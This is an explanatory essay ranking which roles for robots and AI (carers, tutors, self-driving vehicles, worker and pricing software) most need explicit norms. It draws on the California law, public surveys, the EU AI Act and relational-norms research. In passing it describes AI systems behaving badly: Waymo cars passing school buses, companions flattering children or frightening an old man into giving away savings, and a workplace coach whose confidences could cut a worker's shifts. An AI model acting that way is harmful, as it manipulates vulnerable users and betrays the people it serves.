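California's "No Robo Bosses Act", signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) sets out its requirements. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate or can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied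 on the system, and name someone who can answer questions.

The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotion and work assignments and protected independent contractors. The new law protects only employees, so it leaves out most of the drivers and couriers whom apps manage most closely. The word "primarily" also lets employers argue that the software was just one factor among several.

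The human check may miss mistakes. Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing Luis because his scanner was idle for 47 minutes, which he spent helping an injured colleague. The law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind it or other evidence, such as witness interviews, so a manager could confirm the 47 minutes in the scanner's log and fire him. If the law also required the manager to ask Luis what happened, the check would take a few more minutes and catch the mistake.

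## Which roles most need explicit norms

A role most needs new explicit norms when a machine in it can do serious harm and existing rules leave many of the machine's choices open. By that test, machines that care for old people or teach and look after children come first, followed by software that manages workers and sets prices. Self-driving trucks and cars come third, and programs that run power grids and data centres come last.

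Reasonable people could disagree with some of these judgments, so the table gives the reasons for them. It uses the six criteria for ethical stakes and two others: how much discretion existing rules allow, and whether the people affected can object or leave. Intelligent wheelchairs belong with eldercare.

| Criterion | Cars | Trucks | Carers for the elderly | Teachers and minders of children | Managers of systems |
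|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | A crash can kill | A highway crash can kill several people | A fall or a missed tablet can kill; loneliness grows slowly | Pupils can often catch up; unreported abuse may do lasting harm | A blackout can kill; an unfair fare costs cents |
| People exposed, and whether they agreed | Everyone on the street, mostly without agreeing | Other highway users, without agreeing | One user, whose family may have agreed for her | One child at a time; adults agree for the child | Up to millions of people, mostly unaware |
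| Vulnerability and dependence | Mixed; some pedestrians are children | Mostly ordinary drivers | Very high | Very high | Mixed; high for couriers |
| Time for a human to step in | About a second | About a second | Seconds when lifting; hours for most reminders | Minutes to months | Milliseconds in trading; days for a rota |
| Visibility of harm | Crashes are obvious; near misses aren't | Same as cars | Low in a private home | Low until an exam, or for longer | Low when the harm is spread thinly |
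| Shared failure | One update reaches a whole fleet | Same, but fleets are small | Many products may run on one language model | Same as eldercare | One program may already cover everyone |
| Room left by existing rules | Small | Small, with gaps where a duty needs a human body | Large | Large at home, smaller in school | Small for grids, large for pay and prices |
| Ability to object or leave | Passengers can; bystanders can't | Bystanders can't | Weak, especially with dementia | Weak | Weak for workers; almost none for grid customers |

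No role is worst in every row, so the table alone doesn't determine the order. Three groups could each reasonably come first.

### The case for cars and trucks

Self-driving vehicles are among the systems that most need explicit norms because they can kill a stranger within a second or two, too fast for a supervisor to react. The stranger never agreed to the risk, can avoid it only by staying off the roads, and can't switch the vehicle off the way a user can switch off a chatbot. One faulty update can also reach thousands of cars.

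Self-driving vehicles have far more written norms than robots and AI systems in other roles. Traffic codes cover most of what a driver does, and regulators can demand recalls and suspend permits. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, they broke a rule that was already explicit, so clearer wording would not have protected the children.

Some norms are still missing. A few old duties, such as helping an injured driver, assume a human body, and words like "caution" leave investigators to guess what a self-driving car should have done. These gaps are important, but there are few of them, and regulators already know about most.

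### The case for carers and teachers

A seven-year-old can't tell a good tutor from one that flatters her, and a man with dementia may forget that the voice in his kitchen is a machine. Neither can easily complain or switch to another product. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues add that privacy matters more for social robots than for cars, because the robots operate close to people and can record them.

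These machines also have wide discretion. In one evening, a companion may have to decide whether to mention a missed tablet, whether to agree that its owner's daughter is selfish, and whether to keep chatting at 2 a.m. Human carers and teachers face similar choices, but they have training, professional duties and an employer who can dismiss them. A machine that takes over part of their work usually has none of these.

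Critics can reply that most of the harm is slow and that a nearby human guardian can stop it, since a teacher will notice that her class can't do fractions and a daughter who visits on Sunday will see the full pill box. This reply is good for a tutor in a supervised classroom but much weaker elsewhere, because people often buy these machines to cover the hours when no guardian is there. Guardians can also have interests of their own, for example when the son who pays for a companion robot wants to read his mother's conversations.

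Eldercare needs explicit norms slightly more than tutoring does. A school already has staff and procedures for protecting children, which a tutor can use, while an old person who lives alone has nothing similar.

### The case for managers of systems

One decision by a pricing or scheduling program can affect more people than a care robot will ever serve, and most of those people don't know the program exists. Anyone who cares mainly about total harm has a reason to write norms for these programs first.

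Most of these programs work inside fixed limits, though, as Google's cooling system and the software on the main US grid do. Those limits defeat the case for ranking grids and cooling among the roles that most need explicit norms, but not the case for software that sets pay or prices, where the limits often protect only the company. It makes sense to rank the two parts of this role separately. A courier's app ranks just below a companion for someone with dementia because new laws in the EU and California deal with some of the harm to workers.

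### Dropping one criterion at a time

A ranking is more convincing if it doesn't depend on any single criterion. The next table removes each criterion in turn.

| Criterion removed | Effect on the order |
|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Same roles first; trucks and cars lose much of their claim |
| People exposed, and whether they agreed | Same roles first; worker and pricing software has a weaker claim to second place |
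| Vulnerability and dependence | Worker-management software draws level with carers and teachers |
| Time for a human to step in | Same roles first; trucks and cars lose ground |
| Visibility of harm | Same roles first, by a smaller margin |
| Shared failure | Same roles first; worker and pricing software loses ground |
| Room left by existing rules | Trucks, cars and power grids move to the top |
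| Ability to object or leave | Same roles first, by a smaller margin |

Carers and teachers still rank first on their own in six of the eight cases. When vulnerability is left out of the ranking, they tie with software that manages workers, because the reasons for its decisions are also hidden and it reaches many more people.

The order of priority reverses only if existing rules are ignored. People who would put vehicles first and people who would put carers first may therefore agree about the dangers but be answering different questions. A truck is more dangerous than a tutoring program, but a legislature would probably fill more gaps in the rules by spending a year on norms for tutoring programs than on norms for trucks. The answer also depends on the country, since one that has not adapted its traffic law to driverless vehicles may need to start there.

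### What the public would ban

In 2012, a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission asked people where robots should be banned. According to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*, 61% of respondents in Britain chose the care of children, the elderly and disabled people, while 30% chose each of education and healthcare. The EU-wide figures were similar.

The survey grouped children, old people and disabled people together, so we can't tell which group respondents were worried about. Many were also uncomfortable with the idea of a robot walking their dog, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012*, so part of the opposition was probably unease about robots in general.

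Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics* reports that a follow-up survey in 2014 found less positive views of robots overall, but a slight improvement for services to the elderly. The survey also found that 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those without (Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*). Experience may reassure people, but people who like robots are also more likely to seek them out.

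A newer American survey, reported in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), asked about each role separately. 589 people rated how acceptable they found each of a set of AI uses, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They also ticked any of five qualities they thought applied to each use. The table shows three of these qualities.

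| Wording | Acceptability | Risky | Benefits someone | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Using an AI robot to care for children, including feeding and diaper changing" | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% |
| "Relying on an AI robot to provide care for an elderly parent" (including company and hygiene) | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| "Allowing AI to drive a car without any human onboard" | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 28% |
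| "Allowing AI to manage critical infrastructure like electricity and water systems" | 3.51 | 81% | 39% | 29% |
| "Using AI to decide how much employees should be paid and rewarded" | 3.58 | 45% | 51% | 37% |
| "Having an AI robot deliver classroom lectures instead of a human teacher" | 3.72 | 37% | 53% | 58% |
| "Using AI to create employee work schedules" | 5.70 | 13% | 83% | 15% |

Each person rated 12 of the 100 uses, so each use got about 71 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of less than about 0.7 between two averages could easily be chance. The childcare robot is clearly less acceptable than everything else in the table, and work schedules clearly more. The order of the five in between is mostly uncertain, including whether people object more to the eldercare robot than to the driverless car.

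Respondents thought the car was slightly riskier than the childcare robot, yet they found it much more acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues' statistical model for personal uses helps explain why. It estimates how much acceptability changes as the share of people who see each quality rises from none to all. For the gap of about 1.5 points between the car and the childcare robot, the two largest contributions are:

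- unnaturalness: 1.59 × (0.78 − 0.28) ≈ 0.8 points
- benefit: 2.72 × (0.35 − 0.15) ≈ 0.5 points

Public discomfort is a poor measure of how much harm a role can do, but it is better evidence of which products people will resist.

The results also depend heavily on the wording. Nobody sells a robot that changes nappies, so respondents had to imagine one, and they may have pictured it alone with a baby. The robot lecturer belongs to the same role on Kuipers's list but scored almost two points higher.

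The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, carried out with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. The survey asked about the benefits and concerns people saw in eight uses of AI, and driverless cars were the least popular. Two years earlier, people had seen more benefit than cause for concern in robotic care assistants, but by 2024 they no longer did.

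One possible reason for the difference is that the British survey described care robots doing physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes, where staff are nearby, whereas the American one asked about relying on a robot to care for a parent. Only 24% of the British respondents had heard of robotic care assistants, compared with 93% for driverless cars, so opinions about care robots may change quickly. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, a survey of 1,092 people, found that most had a fairly positive view of robots, according to the European Commission.

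Together, the surveys support strict norms for any machine that would look after small children alone, but they don't show whether eldercare or driving should come next. In the British survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act's high-risk list shows what European lawmakers worried about most, though it doesn't rank the areas it covers. There are eight: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

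| Role | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Cars and trucks | Vehicle safety law applies instead of most of the Act's duties, though future vehicle rules must take the Act's requirements into account |
| Carers for the elderly | The list has no entry for companions or helpers; it can still cover one that reads emotions from a face or voice, and medical-device rules may bring in others |
| Teachers and minders of children | The list covers systems that decide admissions, or that assess pupils in schools and steer their learning; a tutor that parents buy for home use probably falls outside it |
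| Managers of systems | The list covers safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, and software that hires, fires or monitors workers; it has no entry for ordinary pricing or trading programs |

The list can reasonably leave out vehicles, because they have their own regulators, but leaving out eldercare is harder to defend. The list concentrates on decisions that deny people something, such as a school place, a loan or a job. A companion robot may make other kinds of decisions, such as when to call a relative or whether to keep someone talking.

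The EU AI Act fills part of this gap. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could apply to an AI companion that frightens an old man into giving away his savings, but probably not to one that sends his private conversations to his son, because sharing them doesn't distort his behaviour. It would also be hard to prove that a companion had slowly made someone dependent on it.

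An amending law that took effect in July 2026 left the ban's date unchanged but postponed most of the duties for listed high-risk systems. These duties were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Schools and employers can therefore use many of the listed systems for another year or more before the duties apply.

### Norms that follow the relationship

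The list also groups together systems that need different norms. A tutor for small children raises worries about dependence and emotional development, while one for adults mainly raises questions about transparency and fair access. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, give this example and propose that norms should also reflect the relationship a machine imitates. They describe four functions that a relationship can serve:

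- **Care** means meeting someone's needs without expecting anything back.
- **Transaction** means exchanging benefits fairly.
- **Hierarchy** means coordinating people when one has authority over another.
- **Mating** covers sexual and romantic bonds.

People expect each relationship to serve some functions and avoid others. We expect a teacher to care for pupils and have authority over them, but any romance between them would be a serious wrong. Friends care for each other and usually don't keep track of who owes what.

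Suppose someone tells a chatbot that he is lonely and has nobody to talk to, and it replies that it can't discuss his personal life. Earp and colleagues point out that that reply may be appropriate for a maths tutor but would be a failure for an app that screens people for mental health problems. A single rule for all chatbots would get one of the two cases wrong.

In earlier studies of Americans, several of the same researchers found that expectations about these functions predicted moral judgements better than did how closely two people were related or how close they felt. That evidence comes from relationships between humans. Earp and colleagues also say that their model describes what people expect, which may not be what is right.

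A relationship with an AI usually involves a third party, the company that runs the system. A family that can no longer afford a nanny will normally help the child through the change, but a company that shuts down an AI companion may have no such concern for its users.

The proposal is harder to apply when one machine has two roles. Suppose a warehouse uses the same app to assign shifts and to offer its staff a friendly "wellbeing coach". Dana tells the coach that her back has hurt all week. The app is acting as both a carer, who would try to help her, and a manager, who might give her fewer shifts.

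Cutting Dana's shifts would be wrong because of the relationship in which she shared the information. She expected care, and the company would be using what she said in a transaction. Thinking about relationships also suggests a norm that nothing a worker tells the coach may affect her shifts or pay without her consent. An inspector could test this by sending the coach some invented complaints.

But suppose Dana says that her painkillers have made her dizzy and she is about to drive a forklift. Keeping this secret could get a colleague killed. The four functions show that two roles conflict, but they don't determine which should take priority, so someone has to write an exception. The coach could tell Dana not to drive and, if she insists, warn her that it is about to alert the supervisor. It would tell the supervisor only that she isn't fit to drive today.

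Earp and colleagues suggest giving a machine one primary role and strictly limited secondary ones, and perhaps letting users choose how many roles to combine. Letting users choose won't protect Dana much, because her employer picks the app. A better norm would forbid employers from combining the roles of manager and confidant in one system.

A more useful suggestion is for companies to publicly declare each system's role, with regular surveys to check whether users see it the same way. If a third of pupils describe their AI maths tutor as their best friend, its maker should have to meet the norms for companions as well.

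The approach is of little use for cars and power grids, since a pedestrian has no relationship with a car beyond sharing the road. It is most useful for carers and teachers, which are also the roles where existing rules leave the most conduct unspecified.

### Armed robots and companion chatbots

Kuipers's list from 2016 leaves out armed robots, which would rank above every role on it. A robot that chooses and attacks human targets can kill in seconds, and the people it attacks can't object or leave. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but applying these rules takes difficult judgement that a machine may lack. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

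In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, letting AI make decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles scored 1.34, the second-lowest of the 100 uses after nuclear bombs at 1.31. Yet 64% of British respondents in 2012 named military and security work as a priority for robots. The two results are compatible because military work also includes tasks such as defusing bombs. The most urgent norm concerns who decides to attack. It should require more than a human's quick approval, since Holbrook's experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine's advice.

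The companion chatbot role needs explicit norms about as much as the carer and teacher roles do. The need is a little lower when the user is a healthy adult, who chose the product and can delete it, and higher when the user is a child. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) considers companion AI the area with the most acute lack of governance and the strongest evidence of harm. It also says that most of the research relies on one-off surveys or people's recollections, so even the strongest evidence is limited in showing how attachments develop over months.

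Users of AI companions are unsure which norms apply. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity made sense with a machine, and one was confused when her companion broke her expectations of commitment during a role-played date. Several worried that others would find the relationship shameful. People with this worry may hide the relationship from friends, who then can't notice if something goes wrong.

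The public mostly disapproves of romantic relationships with AI. In the American survey, a romance with an AI system that interacts through voice or text scored 2.11, and 91% of respondents called it unnatural, but only 46% called it risky. Lawmakers should give the disgust little weight, because being unusual doesn't make a relationship harmful.

Regulators have good reason to limit what a company can do to someone who is attached to its companion chatbot. After an update to the companion app Replika, its chatbots stopped responding to sexual advances, and the sudden change distressed some users. The company may have had good reasons for the update, but a norm could still require it to warn users in advance and let them keep their past conversations.
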